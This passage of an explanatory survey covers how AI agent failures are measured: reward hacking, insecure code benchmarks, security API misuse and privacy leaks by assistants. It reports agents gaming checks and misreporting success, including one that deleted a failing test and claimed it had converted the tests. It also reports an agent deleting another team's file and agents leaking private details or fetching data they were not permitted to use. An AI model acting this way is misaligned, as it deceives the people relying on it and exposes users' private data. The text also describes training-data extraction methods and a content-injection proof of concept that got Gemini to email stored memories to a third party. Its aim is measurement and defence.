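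Maintainers miss bugs too. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle cases that the accepted code did not handle. In one project, an automated audit found a security hole in the accepted code. So although a maintainer's approval is in some respects a stricter measure than a set of tests, it does not prove that the code works.

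### Agents that cheat on tasks

All these measures become less reliable if the agent tries to pass the check instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. If r depends only on the check, an agent that cheats successfully gets r = 0.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

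The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but a gap between 4% and 51% is far too big to be due to chance. The scenarios include other kinds of misconduct, so these percentages are not bug rates. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

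Whether an agent cheats depends on its instructions and surroundings as well as its model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing other agents' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated afterward. Agents that share a record of their work can therefore fail together, which matters for any method that treats their runs as independent.

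Severe cases seem to be much rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it could not get to work, then reported that it had converted the tests. A user who relied on the agent's final message would have scored that run 0.

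### Which bugs self-testing catches

Benchmark scores may make agents look worse than they are in practice. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can test their work as they go. In FrontierCS 2, researchers at Berkeley deleted the central code from the software of 48 published computer science papers and gave agents five hours to write something better. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of them. An agent that can do this can find and fix many of its own mistakes.

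Self-testing works best on bugs that show up as soon as the code runs, such as syntax errors, crashes, calls to functions that no longer exist and damage to features that already have tests. It also catches wrong results on any input the agent tries. An agent that tested the split of 1,000 cents among three people would find the missing cent.

Having an agent test its own code works badly when the code and the tests share a mistake. Suppose the restaurant's customers had paid different amounts, and the user wanted each refund to be proportional to what the person paid. An agent that assumed equal shares would write tests for equal shares, and its code would pass them. The tests would also meet Cognition's requirement that an agent's tests fail on the original code, since the original code had no such function. Tests can also miss an unhandled case, because an agent that did not think of an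 input while writing the code may not think of it while writing the tests. They can miss outdated calls if the agent tests with an older version of a library than its users have.

Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* gives some evidence that models find it harder to find bugs than to write code. Models that score above 90% on standard code-writing benchmarks, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were much worse at finding and fixing subtle bugs. Newer models have probably improved, but a better tester still needs to know what the user wanted. A second agent that writes tests from the request alone would avoid copying the first agent's oversights, although two copies of the same model may well misread the request in the same way. Even a mathematical proof shows only that the code matches a written specification, so it would not reveal that the user wanted proportional refunds.

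## Insecure code and misused security APIs

Code can do everything its user asked for and still let an attacker read private files or take over the server. Functional tests can miss such flaws because they check how a program behaves when people use it as intended. An attacker can send any input and needs only one that the developer did not consider.

### An importer that passes its tests

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to rebuild part of a Java application that manages configuration files. Users upload a ZIP archive of files in YAML, a text format for settings, and the application imports them. The specification required the code to turn each file into a mapping of names to values, but the agent could choose the parsing method.

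The model Kimi-K3 wrote a 207-line class, compiled it, wrote its own tests, and fixed a case in which a corrupt archive would have counted as a successful import. The class passed all 33 of the model's own checks and all 14 of the benchmark's hidden functional tests.

But Kimi-K3 had parsed the files with the default loader of a common YAML library. That loader creates an object of any Java class named by a tag in the file, so whoever writes the file can make the server run code of their choosing. The four hidden security tests uploaded archives with such tags, and all four attacks worked. Three created files on the server, and the fourth made the server contact another machine.

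Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's restricted loader, which rejects these tags, and their versions passed the same 14 functional tests. None of Kimi-K3's 33 checks used a hostile file, so more checks of the same kind would not have helped.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

The benchmark starts from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 are public, and security experts recreated the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. Each vulnerability yields three tasks: filling in the missing functions, rewriting the affected files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The resulting 450 tasks cover seven programming languages and 24 categories of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types.

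The task descriptions cover only what the software should do, as an ordinary user's request would. Hidden tests then attack the running program. Many older security tests searched the source code for the text of the known fix, so an agent could pass some of them by adding a comment. Wu and colleagues therefore checked that their tests fail on the vulnerable code, still fail when the fix is pasted in as comments, and pass on the repaired code.

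Six agents attempted each task once, without internet access and at their highest reasoning setting.

| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure in all three versions of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
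| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

For every agent, more than 70% of the working solutions were vulnerable to the attack. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest security score, so a user who compared the agents on functional tests alone would have picked the least secure one.

These failure rates come from places where human developers had already made a serious mistake, and Wu and colleagues favored the hardest of the public vulnerabilities. The rates therefore don't apply to everyday code, plenty of which never handles input from strangers. The agents also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, each task tests for only one known weakness, so a solution that counts as secure may contain others. The study also has a possible conflict of interest, since several of its authors work on Alibaba's Qwen models and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests, though that model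 ranked in the middle.

Results on small tasks look far better. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) used CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks that each carry a known security risk. Without any instruction about security, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure code in 81.2% of attempts. The gap between 81% and 25% is probably due more to the tasks than to the models.

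The same pattern had appeared in SusVibes, a benchmark first released in December 2025. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 186 feature requests from real Python projects, all for features that human programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability. "Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants and accepting the result with little review. The agent that most often wrote working code, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, did so for 57.0% of the requests, and its code was both working and secure for 11.8% of them.

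In one failure, the agent wrote a password-checking function for the web framework Django. If an account had no usable password, the function returned immediately instead of running a slow dummy check. The flaw would not show up in the function's return value, but an attacker who measures the response time can use the difference to find out which usernames exist.

### Local checks and unstated policies

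Wu and colleagues sorted their results into eight families of weakness. The percentages below are pooled over the six agents.

| Weakness family | Typical flaw | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for some data | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Text from a user runs as a command or database query | 23.9% |
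| Deserialization | Loading a file creates harmful objects, as in the YAML case | 19.0% |
| Access control | A user can open or change someone else's records | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The program accepts malformed or oversized input | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | The server fetches any address a user supplies | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | A response includes data it should leave out | 0.7% |

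The last figure corresponds to a single success in 144 attempts.

Memory-safety flaws are the easiest to avoid because the defense is usually a short check in the code the agent is already writing. In one task, six agents had to restore a C++ function that follows references from one image to another. An attacker can supply an image with no references. Five agents handled this case, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not, and its program crashed.

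In another task, a server had to run the system command that mounts a disk. Four agents passed the folder names as separate arguments, so the system treated them as plain text. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 pasted the names into a single shell command, where a folder name containing a semicolon can start a second command. Both versions passed the same functional tests.

Preventing server-side request forgery requires deciding which addresses a program may load from, and the code itself does not settle this. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, can load a file from a user-supplied address. All six agents wrote code that would read any file on the server's disk, including the system's list of user accounts. The official fix allows only files inside the models folder.

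How far the agents are to blame for this is debatable. The task did not state which files the server was allowed to read, and the agents had no one to ask. A cautious developer would still have suspected that "any file" was wrong. But for these two families, r depends on a policy that somebody has to write down, much like the bank's policy on whether a reply may confirm that Peter is a customer.

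### Security APIs

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. Security APIs provide encryption, password hashing and secure connections. A program can use them in ways that run without error but provide no protection. The MD5 password function described earlier is one example.

Another misuse is a constant encryption key written into the source code. Encryption and decryption work, but anyone with a copy of the program can find the key and decrypt the data. A salt, which a program mixes into a password before hashing it, should be random and different for each user. If the salt is always the same, two users with the same password get the same hash, and an attacker can test each guess against every account at once.

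To connect securely, a program needs to check that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate and that the certificate names the server the program meant to reach. If it skips the second check, called hostname verification, an attacker with a valid certificate for some other website can pose as that server. An ordinary test connects to the real server, so it passes whether or not the program makes these checks.

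*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, University of Auckland, 2026) measured how often models make such mistakes in Java. The researchers described 12 functions, such as deriving a key from a password, in three ways each. Each model wrote 30 programs for each of the 36 descriptions. A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the required API. A scanning tool and a human reviewer then looked for 13 known kinds of misuse.

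GPT-5.5 produced 1,019 valid programs out of 1,080, and 36.6% of them contained at least one misuse. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, produced 973, of which 58.5% contained misuse. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, and neither model could compile, test or revise its programs. The figures therefore describe first drafts, and a current coding agent would probably do better. One person did all the manual review.

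General-purpose scanners may not catch these mistakes. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, had three older models write encryption programs in Rust. Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. The researchers' purpose-built checker found flaws in 57% of the programs that compiled. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found none of these flaws and raised two false alarms.

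One recurring flaw was nonce reuse. A nonce is a number that a program should use only once with a given key. In AES-GCM, one of the two encryption methods tested, reusing a nonce can let an attacker forge messages. The compiler checks the nonce's length but cannot detect reuse.

### The same flaw in every sample

The Auckland study sampled the same request unusually many times, which makes it possible to separate random from systematic failure. Llama's 58.5% is an average over functions with very different results. Every valid program Llama wrote for symmetric encryption, message authentication, key derivation, secure sockets, hostname verification and certificate validation contained a misuse, while none of its valid programs for asymmetric encryption or digital signatures did.

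GPT-5.5 also had no detected misuse of those last two functions or of random number generation, but key derivation, key storage and secure sockets remained risky. Lu and colleagues point out that the risky functions require several decisions that the request does not mention, such as how to choose the salt and how many times to repeat the hash.

Resampling is unlikely to help when every sample has the flaw. Some of the uniformity may come from Llama's sampling settings (temperature 0.4, top-p 0.8), but that makes little difference to an operator who uses the same settings.

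Al Mamun and Uddin's results support the same conclusion. With plain prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for working and secure code rose only from 81.2% at pass@1 to 87.4% at pass@5. If each attempt had failed independently with a probability of 18.8% on every task, about 0.02% of tasks would have remained unsolved after five attempts, but 12.6% did.

Weaker models can gain more. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, went from 53.6% to 75.6%.

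Attackers can also exploit a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) argues that a model tends to introduce the same hidden flaw when it builds the same visible feature. An attacker who knows which model built an application could then predict the application's weaknesses from its features, without seeing the code. If thousands of small businesses ask the same model for a login page, an attack that works on one page may work on many of the others.

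Changing the prompt is more promising than repeating it, since even a single-character change can add or remove a security check. Changing the model may help more. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the best agent secured 113 of the 450 tasks, while the six agents together secured 198. No agent secured the other 252 tasks (56%). *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study that verifies generated C++ code, draws three solutions per task to find out whether flaws come from the model or from a single sample.

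### How existing flaws spread

Agents often add code to projects that already contain security flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents copy those flaws.

The experiment used 20 pairs of tasks built from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent had to fill in a missing piece of code where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check. Each agent attempted every task five times. A solution succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer triggered it.

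All five agents did worse when the similar code was insecure, by 35.4 percentage points on average and by at least 25. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with a success rate of 91% next to secure code and 42% next to insecure code. The comparison has no neutral version, so the gap combines the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones.

A second experiment separated the two. Agents wrote a new web application in a folder that was either empty or contained unrelated applications. Insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of new applications that were both working and secure by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was much smaller in this experiment, probably because the agent did not need the existing code to do its job.

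That may also explain an earlier result that seems to contradict the C and C++ findings. In an experiment in *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, insecure examples in the prompt made six models' code only 1.0% to 5.5% more vulnerable, which was not statistically significant. The effect seems to be large mainly when the agent has to work from the existing code.

When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases, so ignorance does not explain most of the copying. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar insecure code in 76.5% of cases. An agent's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence by itself, but these explanations are consistent with the controlled comparison.

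Agents rarely volunteered a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in its final message in 11.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. A separate review step therefore looks worthwhile and would require few resources. But the experiment covered only flawed code, so it does not show how often such a review would raise false alarms.

The same agent given the same request can thus have a generation risk of 9% in one repository and 58% in another. Failures within a repository are also linked, because a flaw accepted in one task becomes an example for the next.

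### Reminders

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues reran four agents on all 450 tasks with one extra sentence asking for an implementation "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved, from 18.0% to 19.1%. Functional scores changed by about three points or less.

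A gain of 15 to 21 points from a one-sentence reminder is remarkable, and anyone who uses a coding agent might as well include it. Even with the reminder, more than half of the tasks failed. The three agents that improved with it secured about half of the tasks on memory safety, file paths and deserialization, but almost none on information exposure or server-side request forgery.

There is some evidence against Wu and colleagues' suspicion that the models lack security knowledge even when reminded. In a different survey also called *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 6,382 questions about secure-coding rules. Average scores ranged from 86% to 97%, but one of the four, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, wrote working and secure code for only 60.5% of the CWEval tasks.

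The two results are compatible because recognizing a rule in a question is easier than remembering it while writing code. GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly already had most of the knowledge it needed, since a reminder containing no security facts nearly doubled its score. The failures that remain after the reminder seem to come largely from a lack of information about how people will use the software.

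Having a model criticize and revise its own code can break working programs. When Patir and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the share of programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. Among the working programs, the secure share rose from 71.3% to 95.8%, but the share of all programs that were both working and secure fell slightly. In one task, the model switched to a more modern encryption mode, and the existing decryption code could no longer read the result.

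Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When their agent first had to list the likely weaknesses, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Telling the agent the actual weakness raised the working and secure share only to 15.1%. The drop in working solutions was much smaller in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, possibly because its agents are newer.

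Reminders also reduce the copying of flaws but do not eliminate it. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, a general security reminder brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% next to secure code but only 68% next to insecure code. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style, as many developers routinely do, had the opposite effect. All five agents became more sensitive to insecure examples, and GPT-5.6 Sol's gap grew to 55 points.

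### Retrieved guidance

A more specific remedy is to search security documents for passages relevant to the task and add them to the prompt. Lu and colleagues assembled 2,954 passages from Java documentation, developer guides, secure code examples and descriptions of common mistakes, and inserted the five best matches for each request.

The three search methods that match by meaning reduced misuse among valid programs by 29 to 33 percentage points for Llama and by 22 to 31 points for GPT-5.5. A general instruction to write secure code reduced misuse by 5 points for Llama and 19 for GPT-5.5. With the best of the three search methods, 5.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs still contained misuse. Guidance can remove failures that resampling cannot, because it changes the distribution the samples come from.

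When the search covered only the descriptions of common mistakes, none of GPT-5.5's 1,016 valid programs contained a detected misuse. Those descriptions covered the same 13 kinds of misuse that the graders were looking for, so the result provides little evidence about other flaws.

Finding the right passage is difficult because programming requests rarely include the security risk. Al Mamun and Uddin searched the CWE catalogue with the text of each programming task, and the relevant weakness was among the top five results for 47.1% of tasks. When they had a model generate an insecure solution first and added that to the search, the figure rose to 89.1%.

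The guidance can also mislead a model. One of Al Mamun and Uddin's tasks was to store a value in the header of a web response, where an attacker can use a line break to insert extra headers. Without guidance, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B left out the check for this attack in all five samples. With guidance from the simple search, it blocked the attack, but four of the five samples failed the functional test. One of them accepted only a single language code, so it rejected the lists of preferred languages that browsers normally send. Their full system, which also tests and repairs the code, passed both the security and functional tests in four of five samples.

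## Privacy leaks by conversational agents

Conversational agents can leak private information in their messages, just as coding agents can write programs that disclose too much. This happens in three main ways. A model may reproduce personal details memorized in training. An agent may have the details in its prompt or long-term memory for a good reason but reveal them to the wrong person. Or it may send them to an outside party, such as a shop or a landlord, while carrying out a task.

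### Text memorized in training

The usual test for memorization takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) calls this the most common procedure in research and in the reports developers publish with new models. Testers normally use greedy decoding, so each passage gets one output and a yes-or-no result.

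Most users get sampled outputs and can ask more than once. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the probability p that a single sample reproduces a given passage. They compute p without drawing any samples, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the last 50 tokens. The chance of at least one copy in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

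In one of their examples, Pythia 12B, an open research model, ranked the correct next token first at 49 of the 50 positions and second at the other. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the passage, so the usual test would record no memorization. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, the chance of producing the passage is 16.2% in one attempt and 83% over ten attempts.

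Hayes and colleagues did the same for 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8B-parameter Pythia model and 3.07% from the 12B model. With enough samples, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. The smaller model very rarely reproduced emails it had not seen in training, so lucky guesses explain little of the extraction.

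The higher figures assume a very patient attacker, but the greedy test can also overstate the leak. With the smaller model, an attacker needs more than 17 samples per passage before the share of passages with an even chance of appearing reaches the greedy rate, so someone who asks once or twice will see less than the test suggests. The relevant figure depends on the secret. An attacker who wants a credit card number can tolerate many wrong answers if they have some outside way to check which one is real, and limiting the number of queries would help against that.

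An exact match is also a strict criterion, since a phone number with different spacing is still the same phone number. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count any continuation within five token edits of the original as a match. Greedy decoding from the open model OLMo 2 32B extracted 0.61% of the Wikipedia passages tested exactly. Another 0.81% had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing exactly in a sample, for a total of 1.42%. Counting near matches raised the total to 2.57%. The gap between the greedy and sampling figures grew with model size.

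A reliable estimate of a one-in-a-thousand risk of a near match takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound on the risk and takes about as much compute as 20 samples. Because the method adds exact probabilities instead of counting outcomes, the bound holds with certainty and, unlike a certificate from test runs, needs no δ.

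It is doubtful how far this carries over to personal data. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether older multilingual models could complete email addresses and phone numbers from their training data, in 32 languages. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. But on average about 90% of each recovered address was already recoverable from the prompt, for instance because the prompt named the person and the company. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. On prompts without such hints, the models recovered almost nothing.

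This is a good objection to treating every correct phone number as memorized. It probably does not apply to details that occur many times in the training data, because Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers repeated more often were easier to extract. A number that appears on hundreds of web pages is also less private, however. Companies that fine-tune a model on their own customer records have more reason to worry. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tests such models with 32 samples per prompt and finds that extraction rates differ between languages, even within one model trained on a single multilingual dataset. A test in English may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for customers who write in another language.

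### Contextual integrity

Most agents that leak private information have a legitimate reason to hold it. An assistant cannot book a hospital appointment, for example, without information about the patient's condition. Researchers who study these leaks mostly use contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. A flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it may be passed on (the "transmission principle").

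Suppose Maria has multiple sclerosis, and her assistant remembers her diagnosis, treatment dates and work schedule. She asks it to email her manager for Thursday afternoon off. The manager needs to know when she will be away and perhaps that the reason is medical, so it is appropriate for the assistant to write, "I have a medical appointment on Thursday and will be out from one to five." If the assistant adds that the appointment is an infusion for multiple sclerosis, it leaks her diagnosis, even though Maria told it the diagnosis herself and the same detail would be appropriate in an email to her insurer.

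*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways such leaks arise, and all could happen to Maria. The assistant can give more detail than the task requires, as above. It can send the right detail to too many people, for example by putting the diagnosis in a calendar entry that her whole team can open. Or it can leave the diagnosis out but mention "my monthly infusion at the neurology clinic", from which a manager could work out the diagnosis. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the words "multiple sclerosis" would miss this third kind of leak.

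### Assistants with memory

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of case with ten invented people, each with about 147 personal details about matters such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. Each person had about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord or applying for a loan. The model received all of that person's details as memories and wrote the message for each task five times. A second model then checked which details each message disclosed.

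The leak rate below is the share of details that the model disclosed at least once across the five runs in a task where it should have withheld them. The other column gives the share of necessary details that it included.

| Model | Private details leaked | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
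| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Some leaks were about subjects irrelevant to the recipient. One message to an employer's benefits office included the case number of the user's divorce, and another to a landlord disclosed that the user's nursing license was suspended. More often, a model chose the right subject but disclosed too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial details the office needed and 14% of those it should not have received.

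The share of private details that GPT-5 leaked grew with use, from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Running each task five times raised it to 25.1%. The share would have stayed at 9.6% if GPT-5 had leaked the same details every time, and reached about 40% if every detail had been equally likely to leak on each pass. The actual result falls between the two, so some details leak fairly consistently and others by chance. A user who regenerates an email a few times and sends different versions to different people therefore exposes more than any single test run would show.

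These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The models were told in the prompt that the memories "should be considered" in writing the message, and most of the memories had nothing to do with the task. The models are also more than a year old. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of the labels are missing from the published data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

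*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited what five commercial assistants remember about their users. In June and July 2026, two invented people chatted with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, sharing personal details too unusual for the products to guess. On average, the memories that users can inspect contained about 20% less than the products had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced later disclosure, but all five products still revealed some details afterward. The exact rates matter less than this last finding, because the audit used only two invented people.

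### Agents that send messages and fill in forms

Agents with tools can pass information on without anyone reading it first. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) measures data minimization, the principle that an agent should use a sensitive detail only if the task requires it. Its 246 tasks take place on working copies of a forum, a shop and a site for software projects. In one task, the agent read a chat between colleagues and had to approve a code change. The chat also mentioned that one of them would be away, and the agent included this in its public comment.

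GPT-4o leaked something in 36.2% of tasks, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.8%. Most leaks occurred in tasks that called for a long text. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that asking a model whether it may share a detail overstates how well it will protect privacy in practice, but their data only partly support this. Nearly all the "privacy" scores in that comparison repeat the task-success scores from another table, apparently by mistake. With the correct figures, GPT-4o scored much lower when performing tasks (63.8%) than when asked (91.5%), but both Llama models scored higher when performing tasks.

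*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, tests agents on 125 office writing tasks, each with four facts to include and four to leave out. In the paper's illustration, a data scientist wants a bigger computing budget, and the agent tells the head of department that the team plays video games when the machines are down. The share of messages with at least one leak ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Agents leaked more when they wrote to a superior than to a subordinate, and they were generally more careful with people outside the company.

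Real work consists of many such messages, and the chance of at least one leak grows with each message. Staab and colleagues built a benchmark, PrivacyBench, of 986 sequences of about six tasks each, in which new emails and calendar entries keep arriving. Six models completed 68.1% to 89.5% of the single tasks without a leak, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of the sequences. If leaks were independent across tasks, a model that avoided them in 89.5% of tasks would complete about 51% of six-task sequences without one. This is close to the highest observed rate of 52.9%, so the leaks seem to be spread fairly evenly over the sequences.

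Users may not notice these leaks. In a pilot with the agent OpenClaw, Staab and colleagues found 87 leaks in 240 tasks, and in 67 of those cases the agent completed the task. For example, when it scheduled a meeting to dismiss an employee, it revealed the covert investigation to that employee. If r recorded only task success, it would be 0 in all 67 cases.

These tests involved no attack, but Jarin and colleagues also tested Gemini with outside content written to draw out the user's stored memories. Gemini emailed 31.9% of the stored details to a third party. The researchers present this as a proof of concept for one product.

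### Deciding what counts as a leak

For each private fact f, PrivacyBench lists the set A(f) of people who may know it. This gives a usable risk function:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ discloses some } f \text{ to anyone outside } A(f)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The output y has to include the recipient, because whether a sentence is a leak depends on who receives it. The list is still a simplification, since it leaves out the purpose of sharing the information. Maria's manager might be entitled to know her diagnosis when Maria asks for lighter duties, but the agent shouldn't mention it in an email to the manager about the budget.

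People also disagree about what belongs on the list. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label every combination of detail and task as three kinds of people would, from very private to unconcerned, and kept a label only if all three agreed. On average, that left about 56 of a person's 147 details without a label for a given task, so more than a third of the possible disclosures do not count either way. This suits a benchmark that looks for clear violations, but an operator's agent will still have to decide those cases.

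Studies differ in what they count as a disclosure. The judge in CIMemories counts a detail only if the message states it completely and explicitly, so it would not count Maria's "monthly infusion" as a leak. *InferPriv* (2026) instead estimates what a recipient could infer, and corrects for lucky guesses by comparing with messages written without the sensitive memories. Across 98 combinations of private detail and task, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to leak on the same ones (a correlation of 0.71), so one company's model may be a poor check on another's.

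Even explicit disclosures are hard to score. In CI-Work, people agreed with the labels in 82.5% to 95% of cases and with the automatic judge in 83% to 91%. By that judge's scoring, GPT-5 disclosed 11.2% of the sensitive facts. The rate of disagreement is about as large as this leak rate, so small differences between models in such tests are weak evidence that one leaks less than another.

### Remedies and their cost

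An agent that discloses nothing has r = 0 but is useless, so a leak rate should be reported with a measure of usefulness. In CI-Work, models that included more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more, but the correlation was moderate (0.40). In CIMemories, GPT-5 included about as many necessary details as Qwen3 32B and leaked barely a third as many private ones. A given model does face a trade-off between usefulness and privacy, but a better model can improve on both.

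The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. In AgentDAM, Zharmagambetov and colleagues told agents which kinds of information are sensitive and showed them worked examples. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 36.2% to 8.5%, but its task success also fell, from 45.5% to 41.5%, mostly because it refused harmless requests. Results were much weaker in two other tests. In CIMemories, stricter instructions made GPT-5 leave out private and necessary details alike. In PrivacyBench, a privacy instruction changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. The results probably differ because the sensitive details in AgentDAM are irrelevant to the task whoever reads the result, whereas in the other two tests the agent has to work out who may know what. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), which had models keep a number secret, found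 that longer instructions are not always safer.

Reasoning has had mixed effects on leaks. In CIMemories, the reasoning version of one Qwen model leaked less than the ordinary version. *Loose Lips* (2026), which studies conversations between agents, reports that reasoning models leak more and that leaks increase with the number of rounds. This may be because a model in CIMemories writes a single message, while in a conversation the other agent can keep asking.

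In PrivacyFlow, the defense that Staab and colleagues propose, a planning stage reasons in a fixed order before the agent acts. It rates how sensitive each item is, traces where it came from and why, and simulates what the recipient could infer from it. It then approves a reduced version of the plan, blocks the plan or asks the user. PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a detected leak by 22 to 55 percentage points while keeping most of the agent's usefulness. Asking the user lets the agent complete more tasks with permission, but the user then has to do some of the work they wanted to delegate.

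Another approach is to keep the data away from the agent. In AgentDAM, having GPT-4o remove unnecessary details from the input first worked poorly. AirGapAgent, an earlier design, also uses a separate model, which passes on only the data the task requires. *GapLeak* (2026) argues that such designs limit which data a web agent is authorized to use but not which data it can reach. When information is missing, the agent may fetch it from a source it has no permission to use, and a manipulative website can then get the agent to disclose it. Instructing the agent to use as little access as possible only partly prevented this and lowered task success.

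The limit therefore has to be in the software around the model. If Maria's assistant cannot open her medical memories while it writes to her employer, it cannot copy her diagnosis from them, whatever tokens the model samples. But it also cannot help her explain why she needs lighter duties unless she supplies the diagnosis herself.

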